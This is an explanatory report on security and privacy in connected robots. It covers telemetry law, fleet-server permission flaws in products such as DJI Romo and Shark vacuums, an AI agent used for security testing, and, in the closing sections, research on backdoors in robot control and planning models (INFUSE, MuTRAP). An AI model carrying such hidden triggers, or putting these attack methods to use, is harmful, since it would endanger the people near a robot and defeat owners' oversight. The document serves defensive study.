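A warehouse robot might fail to grip a torn box and upload the pictures and joint positions from the attempt. Staff or software at the robot's maker pick this recording out of thousands of routine ones and label the error. The maker retrains the model on it and sends new weights to the whole fleet, so robots in a competitor's warehouse also become better at holding torn boxes. Deleting the recording would not undo that training.

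Sessions with a remote operator are especially useful because they pair each picture with a correct action. The Norwegian-American company 1X explains on its website that if a person can do a task while seeing only through the robot's cameras, a neural network could in principle learn to do it from the same pictures. 1X does not rely on customers alone for such data. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that early NEO robots collect data as they carry parts around the company's own factory.

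NEO is a humanoid robot for the home, made by 1X. Its product page, *NEO*, lists two cameras, four microphones and a "scheduled expert mode" for chores the robot doesn't know. In this mode, according to Fortune (2026), a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over the robot's body and cameras. In a trial for a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) quotes chief executive Bernt Børnich on why customers should accept this: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

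### What makers state about consent, retention and viewing

According to AI News, owners of 1X's NEO must approve each remote session and can end it at any time. They can also refuse to share data, and the lights around the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected. The Robot Report adds that 1X promised "no go" zones and the ability to blur faces. These controls all belong to the owner. A visitor, such as a plumber or a child's friend, has no say in approving a session and may not know what the colour of the lights means.

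1X's general legal documents contain much less. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website, orders and job applications, but gives no rules for NEO's video or sound. The *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) refer customers to that policy and postpone the terms of sale until the purchase, so customers pay the deposit before seeing them. They can still get the deposit back for 14 days after 1X invites them to buy.

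According to Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice*, Stretch, a robot that moves boxes in warehouses, needs an internet connection and automatically sends service logs whenever it has one. The logs may contain camera images, which staff use to diagnose collisions, falls and times when the robot loses track of its position. Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which applies to the company's services generally, covers "photos, videos, or recordings of you and/or of your environment".

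| Robot or policy | Consent or choice | Retention | Human viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | The robot sends logs automatically when online | Six months after upload, or longer if the logs remain useful | Support and product staff |
| Spot | The owner can switch off image logging and choose which logs to send | As for Stretch | As for Stretch, with a warning that engineers may look and listen |
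| NEO | The owner approves each remote session and can refuse data sharing | No period specific to the robot in the general policy | Remote operators employed by 1X |
| Figure's general policy | Use of the services counts as consent | As long as the company needs the data for its services or business purposes | No specific rule for staff who view recordings |

Boston Dynamics deletes logs after six months only if it no longer needs them for a service request or for "performance improvements", and a recording that helps to train a model could remain useful for years. Figure reserves the right to transfer all personal data to another company in a merger or bankruptcy. When Embodied closed, owners of its Moxie robot lost the robot's voice. If a company that held household video closed, the recordings could also go to a buyer the household never chose.

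Conversations can also reach another company. UBTECH's *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy*, which covers a small talking robot, allows voice chats to be kept for a time as the robot's "memory". The chat function uses Alibaba's language model Qwen. UBTECH advises users not to disclose private information about themselves or others when they use the robot outside the home.

### What the GDPR requires

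The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who can be identified, directly or by combining sources. It also binds companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. For a robot's telemetry, this will usually be the maker, while a warehouse operator is responsible for its own use of the robot's cameras. The *AimMaster Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers the remote-operation platforms of the Chinese maker AGIBOT, names a different responsible company for each market.

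Under Article 6, a controller needs at least one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override. A contract with the owner can justify telemetry that the robot's service needs to work, but not recordings of a guest or a warehouse worker, who has signed nothing with the maker. For them, the maker will usually have to rely on legitimate interests and show why it needs the recording. Consent is a poor basis at work because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Consent must also be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give, so a clause that treats any use of a service as consent would be weak in Europe.

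Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller that collects data from people to tell them who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, and who will receive it. The controller must also tell them about any transfers outside the EU, how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide that, and what rights they have. A person who uses a robot at home for purely private purposes is exempt from the GDPR, but the company that receives the recordings is not.

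### Does the G1 breach the GDPR?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the G1's telemetry breaches both articles. Their claim depends first on whether battery charge and joint positions are personal data. In the 2016 *Breyer* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's internet address can be personal data for a website that can legally have the visitor identified. A robot's serial number could also be personal data if Unitree can match it to a buyer or an account. Reports from a G1 used at home by a single owner would then describe that person's habits. The link to any one person is much weaker for a robot that 20 researchers share in a university laboratory.

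Even if the reports are personal data, the researchers' claim about Article 6 is incomplete because it rests on the absence of consent. Unitree could instead rely on its contract or on a legitimate interest in maintenance, but it would then have to explain why maintenance requires the position of every joint every five minutes. The network recording cannot prove that Unitree has no valid basis, although the burden is on Unitree to show one.

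Another EU law may give the researchers a better argument. At the time of the study, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive generally required companies to get consent before reading information from a user's connected device, unless doing so was strictly necessary for a service the user had requested. The rule applied even to information that wasn't personal.

The claim about Article 13 is stronger, because owners can let a robot join a network without being told who will receive which data, or for how long. Unitree's statement came after the study and was too general to provide this information. The policy that Unitree (2023) published for the app of its Go2 robot dog doesn't provide it either. That policy covers a different product, and says both that device-control data will stay on the user's devices and that users' information "will be stored in the People's Republic of China". The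 breach would be clear if a private buyer of a G1 received no other notice. The researchers found none on or around their robot, which is good evidence that buyers receive none, although the search didn't cover every contract and app screen that a European customer might see.

Data stored on servers in Singapore may still count as transferred to China if people there can access it remotely. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in China could access European users' data remotely without adequate safeguards. TikTok appealed. For the G1, an investigator would need to know who can read the reports as well as where Unitree stores them. Americans debating whether to bar foreign-made robots have raised similar concerns about Chinese access.

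### What the Data Act gives a robot's user

The GDPR protects the people that data is about. The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives rights to the user of a connected product, meaning the person or company that owns, rents or leases it. Before the user agrees to a contract, the seller or lessor must explain what data the product can generate, roughly how much, and whether it does so continuously. They must also explain where the data is stored, for how long, and how the user can retrieve or erase it.

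Afterwards, the user can demand the data that the maker readily holds, free of charge, in a machine-readable format and at the same quality the maker has. Where relevant and feasible, the maker must provide this access continuously and in real time. The user can also have the data sent to another company, such as an independent repair firm. The maker needs a contract with the user before it may use non-personal data. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access by design, where relevant and feasible.

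The right covers raw and lightly processed data, but not information the maker's software infers from them. In exceptional cases a maker can refuse access to protect trade secrets, and it can restrict access that would seriously endanger safety or security. If the data describe somebody else, the user needs a legal basis under the GDPR to receive them.

These limits matter for Stretch. Boston Dynamics tells customers that they cannot inspect service logs because the logs contain details of the robot's internal systems. A European customer could reply that the camera and joint readings in the same encrypted file are raw data, and ask the company to separate them from its software's interpretations. An owner of a G1 in the EU could also ask Unitree for the data it holds from the robot. A complete answer would make it possible to check the 2025 study's claims without dismantling another robot.

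### Bystanders and accident evidence

Suppose the warehouse robot has swung its box into the worker at the returns shelf. The joint positions show how the arm moved, but not where the worker's hand was, whether the box blocked the camera, or whether someone shouted a warning. Spot's performance metrics would have the same gap, since they register a collision without images. Pictures and sound are the best evidence of what happened to bystanders, but they also expose those bystanders to the maker.

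An outright ban on recording people would therefore hurt the injured worker, who may need the video to contradict the maker's account, but constant uploading would put every worker under surveillance to capture a rare event. Keeping a short recording on the robot would ease this conflict, because most inquiries into a collision need minutes of video, not months. Ten minutes from the 5-megabit camera take up 375 megabytes. A robot could store that much on board, overwrite it continuously, and preserve it only after a collision, an emergency stop or a request from someone nearby. The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data needed for a legal claim, so it would not force the operator to delete the preserved recording.

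Such a buffer would miss some accidents. A gentle push that injures a frail person might not trigger it, and a report made two days after an injury would come too late to save the recording. The recording would also not show that the operator had moved the shelf the day before. Blurring faces would protect identities but could hide whether the worker was looking at the robot.

If only the maker can decrypt the recording, the inquiry depends on a company that may be at fault. The injured worker is not the robot's user under the Data Act, and can request only their own personal data under the GDPR. A claim may also begin long after a recording kept for six months has been deleted. The operator therefore has reason to obtain its own copy soon after an accident and store it in a form that lets others detect later changes.

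## How fleet servers can reach many robots at once

The two-way connection between a fleet server and its robots lets the maker fix software errors without visiting thousands of homes and warehouses. It also means that one mistake in the server's rules can expose every robot that connects to it. The best-documented mistakes involve vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and Unitree's walking robots, few of which run on foundation models. A robot controlled by a VLA depends on the same identity checks, permissions and updates, and if these fail, a large arm or a humanoid can do more damage than a vacuum cleaner.

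### How a robot proves its identity

A serial number can't prove a robot's identity, because anyone can copy it from the label. Robots therefore commonly use a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays on the robot, and the public key goes into a certificate, a small file that names the robot and carries the maker's digital signature. In simplified form, the server sends the robot a new random number *r* each time the robot connects. The robot computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *r*), and the server runs Verify(public key, *r*, *s*), which only a signature from the matching private key can pass. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded *s*, because the next connection uses a different *r*.

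An owner's phone app usually proves its identity with a token, a string of characters that the server issues after the owner logs in. The app attaches the token to every request, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires.

Servers use keys and tokens for authentication, to establish which robot or account is connecting. Authorisation separately determines what that robot or account may do. A server can identify a robot correctly and still give it the wrong permissions. A tester at the security company Finite State calls the Shark case "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*).

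### How a broker passes messages

Home and office routers normally block connections from outside, so the robot opens a connection to the server and keeps it open. Many makers' servers run a message broker, a program that receives messages and passes them on. Each message has a topic, a label such as "robot 12, battery" or "robot 12, commands". The robot publishes its battery level to the first topic and subscribes to the second, while the owner's app subscribes to the first and publishes commands to the second. One subscription can cover many topics, which lets support staff watch a whole fleet.

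The broker should deliver messages about a robot to an account, or accept that account's commands for the robot, only if the account is allowed to use it. For most households, that means one robot. A robot's own certificate should cover only that robot. Reading data and sending commands also need separate permissions, because a repair firm may need to read a robot's battery data without being able to drive it.

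If the maker leaves out this test, R(*a*) becomes the entire fleet for every valid account. An attacker can then buy one robot, extract its login details and use them to reach all the others. The maker usually writes the permissions even when it rents the broker from a cloud company such as Amazon, so the cloud company can correctly enforce rules that are wrong.

### One key for the Go1 robot dogs

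In 2021, Unitree released the Go1, a four-legged robot that cost less than $4,000 in the United States. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* describes a program on the robot that connected it to CloudSail, a Chinese remote-access service, when an internet connection was available. CloudSail then created a tunnel, a private connection that let someone elsewhere reach the robot. Researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that one management key opened tunnels to every active Go1 on the service. Using the key did not require the owners' consent, and the robots' control pages and camera streams needed no login.

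The researchers confirmed the flaw on each other's robots, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The service's data listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some time, but only two were active when the researchers looked. The larger number shows how many robots the key might have reached over the years, not how many were broken into. The security group AHA! warned in its official notice, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), that an intruder could also have used a robot to enter the network around it.

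Unitree rejected the word "backdoor". In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said that the tunnel let owners control their robots remotely, that owners could see the program among the robot's files, and that hackers had illegally obtained a key held by the outside provider. Makris told Axios that he could not tell whether Unitree had intended surveillance or just built the system badly.

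The researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025. Unitree says it changed the key on 24 March and shut the tunnel down on 29 March. AHA! records an unconfirmed warning to the company in December 2023. AHA! advised owners to disable the tunnel program on their robots as well, because the robots would be exposed again if Unitree issued another valid key.

### The Romo owner who reached thousands of vacuums

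In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to work out how the robot communicated, then connected his own program to DJI's servers with his robot's token. The token was genuine, but DJI's message broker did not limit its access to his robot. According to DroneXL (2026), the broker lacked per-topic permissions.

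Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of The Verge's first report, describes a live demonstration on 10 February. Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had listed about 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. Azdoufal was then given the serial number of a Romo that a Verge journalist had been reviewing. He could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the journalist's home.

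He could not drive that robot or use its camera, because DJI had already blocked those functions. He showed live video from his own Romo and said he had earlier tested remote control and video with a friend. An IT executive in France watched his own robot's camera feed through a limited version of the program. The demonstration therefore proved access to data from thousands of robots, but to video from only a few whose owners had agreed. Because of the same missing check, video from many more robots had probably been available. DJI called the risk to live video theoretical. It said it had found that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, but acknowledged "a handful of potential exceptions".

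DJI also pointed out that the Romo encrypts its messages. DroneXL calls this "true and beside the point". The messages leaked after reaching the server, where the broker delivered them to the wrong customer.

DJI says it discovered the flaw itself in late January, issued a first patch on 8 February and completed the repair on 10 February. The first patch had missed some of its servers. Half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that the problem was already resolved. By the next morning, Azdoufal's program could reach no robots, including his own. DroneXL reported that at least one further flaw was still open on 17 February, and expected the case to feature in American arguments about Chinese-made devices.

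### What 674,000 replies from Shark vacuums mean

SharkNinja's vacuum cleaners use certificates to connect to a broker that the company rents from Amazon. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that a vacuum's certificate also carried permissions for other vacuums. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), Amazon divides its data centres into isolated regions, and one certificate could give access to any Shark device in its region.

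The cloud also keeps a record of each vacuum's settings, which the vacuum reads and acts on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, this record could contain system commands that the vacuum would run with full privileges. The permissions mistake therefore gave an attacker control of the robot's software as well as access to its data.

tokay0 tested the attack on two vacuums he had bought. He took control of one with the other's certificate and viewed its live camera. He then watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816, or 44%, replied to a probe of the command feature. A reply suggests that a vacuum was online and had the feature. It does not show that tokay0 or anyone else took control of it, or that it had a camera. The count also leaves out vacuums in other regions and any that stayed offline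 that day. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

SharkNinja responded slowly. tokay0 says he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and that the company acknowledged his report on 12 March and later promised to finish the repair by 10 July. The company missed that date, and he published his findings on 13 July. SharkNinja repaired the permissions on its server on 20 July and said it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability. Owners did not have to install anything.

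### Unitree's key service and the G1

In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum reported that Unitree's robots protected their Bluetooth setup with keys written into the software. Makris had published those keys in July. A year later, an intruder needed a robot-specific key to get into the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid, but the robot still had a serious weakness. It would give any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme found that the service would decrypt it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot.

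The key, combined with other errors in the robot's software, gave Laflamme full control of the computer that moves the G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his write-up, which says an intruder could, among other things, switch off collision detection and replace the robot's onboard AI models.

This attack required someone within Bluetooth range, so the cloud flaw did not let a person at a distant computer reach every G1. However, a hijacked robot could attack the next G1 in range, as Laflamme demonstrated with two robots in one room. Spread through a warehouse remains an inference, and its extent would depend on how close the robots come to one another and which software they run.

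Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, about two months after the report, and paid Laflamme a reward. He published the attack, which he named UniBLEed, on 27 August. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that the fix did not stop someone who already had a robot's key or whose account was linked to the robot. New robot software released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it as of 4 December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

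### An AI agent that looks for flaws in robots

Azdoufal is not a security professional, and an AI assistant did much of the technical work for him. In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, a study of what an AI agent built for security testing could do. They gave the agent, CAI, access to three robots and told it only the product names. CAI looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built working attacks. A human operator guided the process and intervened when tests reached the makers' cloud servers.

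The study reports nine flaws in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner, for a total of 38. A co-author's later account, *From Skynet to AI Agents* (IOActive, 2026), lists 16 of them as critical, 14 as high severity, six as medium and two as low, based on the researchers' own scores.

The lawnmower had the clearest fleet flaw. Every mower used the same login details for the maker's broker, and the broker still had its default administrator password. Starting from one mower, the researchers could list 267 connected robots and send commands to any of them. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner did not properly check who had written their updates. Hypershell replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

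CAI took about seven hours in total. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that human experts would need 33 hours, nearly five times as long, but they describe the times as approximate and not as controlled measurements. They write in the abstract that finding such flaws would previously have taken "months of specialized security research", which is hard to reconcile with the 33-hour estimate. An independent human team also obtained similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. The figures support the narrower claim that AI makes this work faster and cheaper.

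The study does not show that anyone could now do the same, because its operators were security specialists and it had no comparison group of beginners. Azdoufal's experience is better evidence on that point, though it is a single case. The study tested only three robots. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading its code, and they saw one data leak once but could not reproduce it. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, also built CAI. Even so, the basic findings are credible because missing logins and shared passwords are easy to confirm. IOActive found similar faults in 2017, identifying nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers.

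### How an update reaches the robot

An over-the-air update can fix a flaw or introduce one. The maker computes a hash of the update file, *h* = H(file), a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the hash and the version number *v* together, producing *s* = Sign(signing key, *h*, *v*). The robot downloads the file, recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a public key it already stores.

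The robot should also refuse a version older than its current one, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall genuine software with a known flaw. It then writes the update to an unused part of its storage, waits until it is safe to restart and tests the new version. If the test fails, it returns to the old version.

The exoskeleton used only a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage to a file, but an attacker who alters the file can compute a new one. Encryption can't replace a signature either, because it hides a file's contents but doesn't prove who wrote them if an attacker can obtain the key. A vulnerability record from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes this problem in Unitree's products. An outsider could obtain the key material that protects the company's updates and alter a file that a robot would then trust. The flaw appeared to affect Unitree's entire range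 as of 26 February 2026. According to the record, there was no publicly documented way to insert such a file without the owner's knowledge, so it does not show that an outsider could have sent altered updates to the fleet.

A valid signature shows that someone signed the file with the maker's key, but the file may still be harmful. If a thief signs an update with a stolen key, or the maker signs new VLA weights that behave badly in dim light, every robot will accept the update. A staged rollout limits the damage by sending the update to a small group first and pausing before the next group.

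The size of the first group determines which faults the maker is likely to notice. If an update causes a visible failure in a fraction *p* of robots during the trial, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure among *n* robots is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 robots, this is 63% for a fault that affects one robot in 100, but less than 10% for one that affects one in 1,000. In a fleet of 50,000, the rarer fault would still affect about 50 robots. Hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular date or object could pass through every stage, because no robot would fail during the trial.

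### Why a server repair is fast, and who controls it

A maker can change a permission on its server once and protect every connected robot, including those whose owners never install updates. A repair to the robot's own software takes longer because the maker has to test it on each model and wait for robots to download it. In October 2025, Laflamme and a colleague contacted Unitree about flaws in its Go2 robot dog. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reports that Unitree released a software patch in February 2026 but would probably leave one flaw open in the EDU version because of what that version's users need.

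| Flaw | Where the repair took place | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel | Server | Three days after publication to change the key, eight to close the tunnel |
| Romo permissions | Server | About two weeks after DJI says it found the flaw |
| Shark permissions | Server | 141 days after the report |
| G1 key service | Server | About two months after the report |
| Go2 control flaws | Robot software | Almost four months after the report, with one flaw likely to remain in the EDU version |

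The times start from different kinds of events, so they allow only a rough comparison. The Shark repair took longer than the Go2 patch, although it required no new software on any vacuum. A server repair is quick once the company decides to make it, but until then an owner can do little except disconnect the robot. SharkNinja acted a week after tokay0 published the flaw, which suggests publicity mattered more than technical difficulty. Unitree handled reports better in the G1 case than in the Go1 case, and it opened a formal programme for receiving them in November 2025.

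Owners also cannot easily check whether a maker has repaired its server. DJI's first statement was wrong, and The Verge discovered this only because Azdoufal was still connected. A robot update at least leaves a version number and a file that outsiders can examine, but the permissions on a maker's server can change again without leaving any trace on the robot. An investigator who wants to know who could command the robot on the day of an accident therefore has to ask the maker for the server's records.

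A fleet server that can send any command to a robot also lets the maker switch it off. daily.dev's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* summarises an engineer's account of a vacuum that stopped working after he blocked its telemetry. He concluded that the manufacturer had disabled it remotely, and later got it running again offline. This is one person's account.

### Keeping one stolen key from opening the fleet

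The most direct defence is to give each robot its own login details and permissions that cover only that robot. A maker can test this before sale by setting up two robots on separate accounts and trying to reach one robot from the other's account. Such a test would have exposed the missing checks in the Romo, Shark and G1 cases. It should cover every function separately, since DJI had blocked remote driving and video while floor plans were still available through the broker.

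Older fleets can be hard to convert. After Makris reported flaws in May 2026 in lawnmowers made by another company, Yarbo, the company said it was rebuilding its system to give each device its own login details in place of the remaining shared ones. It also had to remove old connections that its products no longer needed. A permission check on the current server does not protect a robot that still accepts commands through a forgotten server.

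A secure chip can hold the robot's private key and create signatures without releasing the key. This would make it much harder to copy a robot's identity to a laptop. It would not have fixed the Shark permissions, though, because an attacker with full control of one vacuum could have used its chip to sign in to the broker and then sent commands to the others. The maker's update-signing key needs at least as much protection, since anyone who stole it could sign updates for every robot. Makers can keep it in dedicated hardware away from the fleet server and require two employees to approve each release.

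When robots are operated locally, a server flaw can affect fewer of them. Each robot gets its tasks from the operator's own computer and connects to the maker only for updates or repairs, or not at all. But a local connection needs a login too. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Spanish researchers found that anyone connected to the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces, could watch its cameras and steer it without logging in. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reported no fix.

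In the warehouse, the operator could have the site server hold every update until the integrator has repeated the acceptance tests. That would stop the maker, or someone who had broken into its fleet server, from changing all the robots overnight. It would also delay urgent security patches, so the operator would need a short version of the tests for emergencies and a way to keep the robots off the network while the tests run.

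## Models, software and parts from third parties

Holding every update until the integrator has repeated the acceptance tests protects the warehouse only from faults the tests can reveal. Some faults come inside another company's component and stay hidden until a particular object or word appears. A robot maker may use one company's model, recordings from several laboratories, free software from volunteers, and motors and chips from specialist suppliers, so the customer also depends on companies it has never dealt with.

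### From pretrained weights to motors

The supply chain starts with a model provider's weights and the robot recordings used to train them. Li and colleagues describe one widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, which combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot. They warn that developers often fine-tune VLAs on recordings from "diverse and potentially unvetted sources". A buyer can test a downloaded VLA, but can't tell from its billions of weights what it will do in a scene nobody has tested.

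A software library then loads the weights into the computer's memory. Some model files, including those in Python's pickle format, can contain instructions as well as numbers. If the library opens such a file without restricting what the file can do, the instructions can take over the computer before the model produces any action. Formats such as safetensors store only numbers and descriptive labels, so they cannot carry hidden instructions, but the numbers themselves can still contain a backdoor.

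Middleware passes messages between the programs inside a robot. The best-known example is ROS 2, the open-source Robot Operating System, which runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. ROS 2 usually sends its messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a standard that lets programs find one another automatically on a network. Login checks and encryption are off by default in ROS 2, so the robot's builder has to switch them on. Laflamme found that the DDS layer in Unitree's Go2 robot dog let a device without a login make the robot run a program with full privileges. In a second flaw, the robot accepted action programs stored in the owner's phone app without detecting that someone had altered them.

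Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) argue in *SoK* that humanoids' dependence on Linux, ROS and over-the-air updates exposes them to weaknesses that the usual security models for machines don't fully cover. An advantage of shared software is that anyone can read the source code of Linux and ROS 2.

Firmware, the software built into devices such as cameras and motor controllers, is usually closed. *Defending the Robotic Brain*, by LAB R7, the research arm of the security company VicOne, warns that an attacker could use the flaw in Unitree's update encryption to silently install a malicious AI model. This warning goes further than the official record of the flaw.

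An actuator combines a motor with gears, sensors and often its own controller. A customer can measure its force, speed and stopping time on a test bench. Hidden changes to a chip are much harder to find. North Dakota State University reports that its researchers and a partner university discovered a class of malicious circuits that can leak confidential data and pass existing security checks (NDSU, 2026). They also found a way to detect these circuits. The research covered chips in general and did not identify a compromised robot.

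| Component | What a customer can inspect | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Stated origin, file fingerprint, behaviour in tests | Behaviour under an untested trigger |
| Fine-tuning data | Everything, if the customer holds the recordings; otherwise often a summary | A few altered recordings among thousands |
| Model-loading library | Version, source code, reported flaws | Flaws that nobody has reported |
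| ROS 2 and DDS | Version, source code, whether login checks are on | The maker's closed programs that use them |
| Firmware | Version number and any component list the maker provides | Most of the code |
| Chips | Part number and supplier | Changes to the circuits |
| Actuators | Force, speed and stopping time | Functions that the bench test does not activate |

If the model runs on a provider's server, the customer usually can't inspect the weights or the library that loads them, and can only send requests and study the answers.

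### How a backdoor enters a robot model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates in software or a model. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data, or by retraining a finished model's weights before passing them on. The company that supplies the model may not know the backdoor is there. The Robot Report traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 study in which a small pattern made an image model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, while its answers to other images stayed normal. BadVLA, presented in 2025, applied the idea to models that control robots.

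Let *f* be the clean model, *g* the backdoored one, *x* an ordinary input and *x*′ the same input with the trigger added. The attacker wants *g*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*), so that *g* seems normal, and *g*(*x*′) = *y*, where *y* is an action the attacker chose. An acceptance test that contains only ordinary inputs can't distinguish the two models.

Fine-tuning by the buyer can fail to remove a backdoor for the same reason. It adjusts the weights to reduce the model's average error on the buyer's recordings. If none of them contains the trigger, the hidden response never adds to that error, so reducing the error doesn't require removing it. The backdoor may still disappear if training happens to change the weights it depends on.

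Liu and colleagues classify such an attack by where the attacker first interferes, so a backdoor planted during training counts as a supply-chain attack even if a camera image later triggers it. An investigator who looked only at the accident scene could blame the person who left the trigger object on the table, who may not have known about the backdoor.

### INFUSE, a backdoor that survives fine-tuning

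*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a VLA before its release but has no access to the buyer's data or training. The paper finds that fine-tuning changes the parts of a VLA that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the robot's joint positions and produce its actions. Its attack, INFUSE, hides a backdoor in the parts that change little. According to Li and colleagues, the image-processing part changes little because developers typically freeze it, or train it only lightly, to preserve what it learned from web images.

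The team fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data and then tested them with and without the trigger, an everyday object such as a blue mug. The physical tests used a Franka Research 3 arm, which had to knock an object over, cover it with a towel or put it in a box. Ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results across tasks or groups of tasks.

| Model and setting | Task success without trigger | Task success with trigger | Average attack score, INFUSE | Average attack score, BadVLA |
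|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulation | 92.2–98.0% | 0–5.4% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulation | 88.8–92.4% | 0–20.6% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulation | 14.6–96.0% | 0–1.6% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Franka arm | 18.0–44.0% | 2.0–8.0% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The attack score rises when the trigger makes the robot fail and falls when the backdoor harms ordinary performance. It does not measure whether the robot carried out the attacker's chosen action, so an arm that drops a cup and one that strikes a person would both count as failures. The results therefore show that an attacker can use a trigger to disable a skill, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker can make a robot perform a specific action.

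The physical results need care because even the clean model completed only 29.3% of tasks on the Franka arm. The backdoored model completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it. In the box task, the attack score of 88.9% reflects a fall in success from 18% to 2%. The simulations with OpenVLA and π0.5 are more relevant to a working warehouse because those models succeeded at most tasks until the trigger appeared.

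Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor when Zhou and colleagues placed it in the parts of the model that change most, leaving an average attack score of 10.8%. A buyer's training is therefore some protection against a careless attacker. Zhou and colleagues tested only a few combinations of models and datasets, though they write that INFUSE survives "arbitrary" fine-tuning. The attack score stayed at 87.5% or higher when they compressed the camera images, added noise to them or reset up to a fifth of the model's modules.

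The paper suggests that future defences could look for parts of a model that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This test would need a good baseline, because those parts also change little in clean models. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes searching for triggers and neutralising them without retraining the model. This method is designed for models that learn by trial and error, whereas most VLAs learn by imitating recordings.

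### MuTRAP and a second model that checks the plan

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University in New York investigated backdoors in planners. Their paper, *MuTRAP*, assumes that a large language model stays unaltered on a central server, while each robot uses a small set of extra parameters that adapts the model to a field such as kitchen work. The attacker corrupts only these parameters, so a buyer could inspect the base model thoroughly and find nothing. With INFUSE, by contrast, the base model is corrupt and the buyer's training is clean.

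The team tested seven open language models, from GPT-2 Large to models with 8 billion parameters, on household tasks. When the instruction contained one of two trigger words, the models wrote 97.3 to 100% of the attacker's harmful steps. This measure gives partial credit, so a plan that finds and picks up a knife scores points even if it never reaches the dangerous step. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced harmful steps.

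The backdoored planners also performed normally on average, with each of the five models tested scoring a slightly higher average success rate across six simulated tasks after the attack than before. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. For example, Llama-2-7B's success rate at "work on computer" fell from 96.9% to 61.5%. An operator who compares versions task by task might therefore notice that something has changed without being able to tell what it is.

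Testing a model with random words may also be worth trying as a way to find a backdoor. In a test with GPT-2 Large and ten triggers, unrelated words set off the harmful plan in 2.5% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance, 100 attempts would expose the backdoor with a probability of 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and other models may react less often, but the test takes little effort.

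For a physical demonstration, the team used a UR5e arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. The instruction was to serve an apple, but when the trigger word was added, the planner sent the knife to the hand. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, describes a version in which two extra letters had the same effect. The paper gives no success rate for the physical robot. The team also did not test proprietary models or industrial tasks, and the models it tested are far smaller than the leading planners of late 2026. An attacker would still have to get the trigger into an instruction, perhaps by speaking to the robot.

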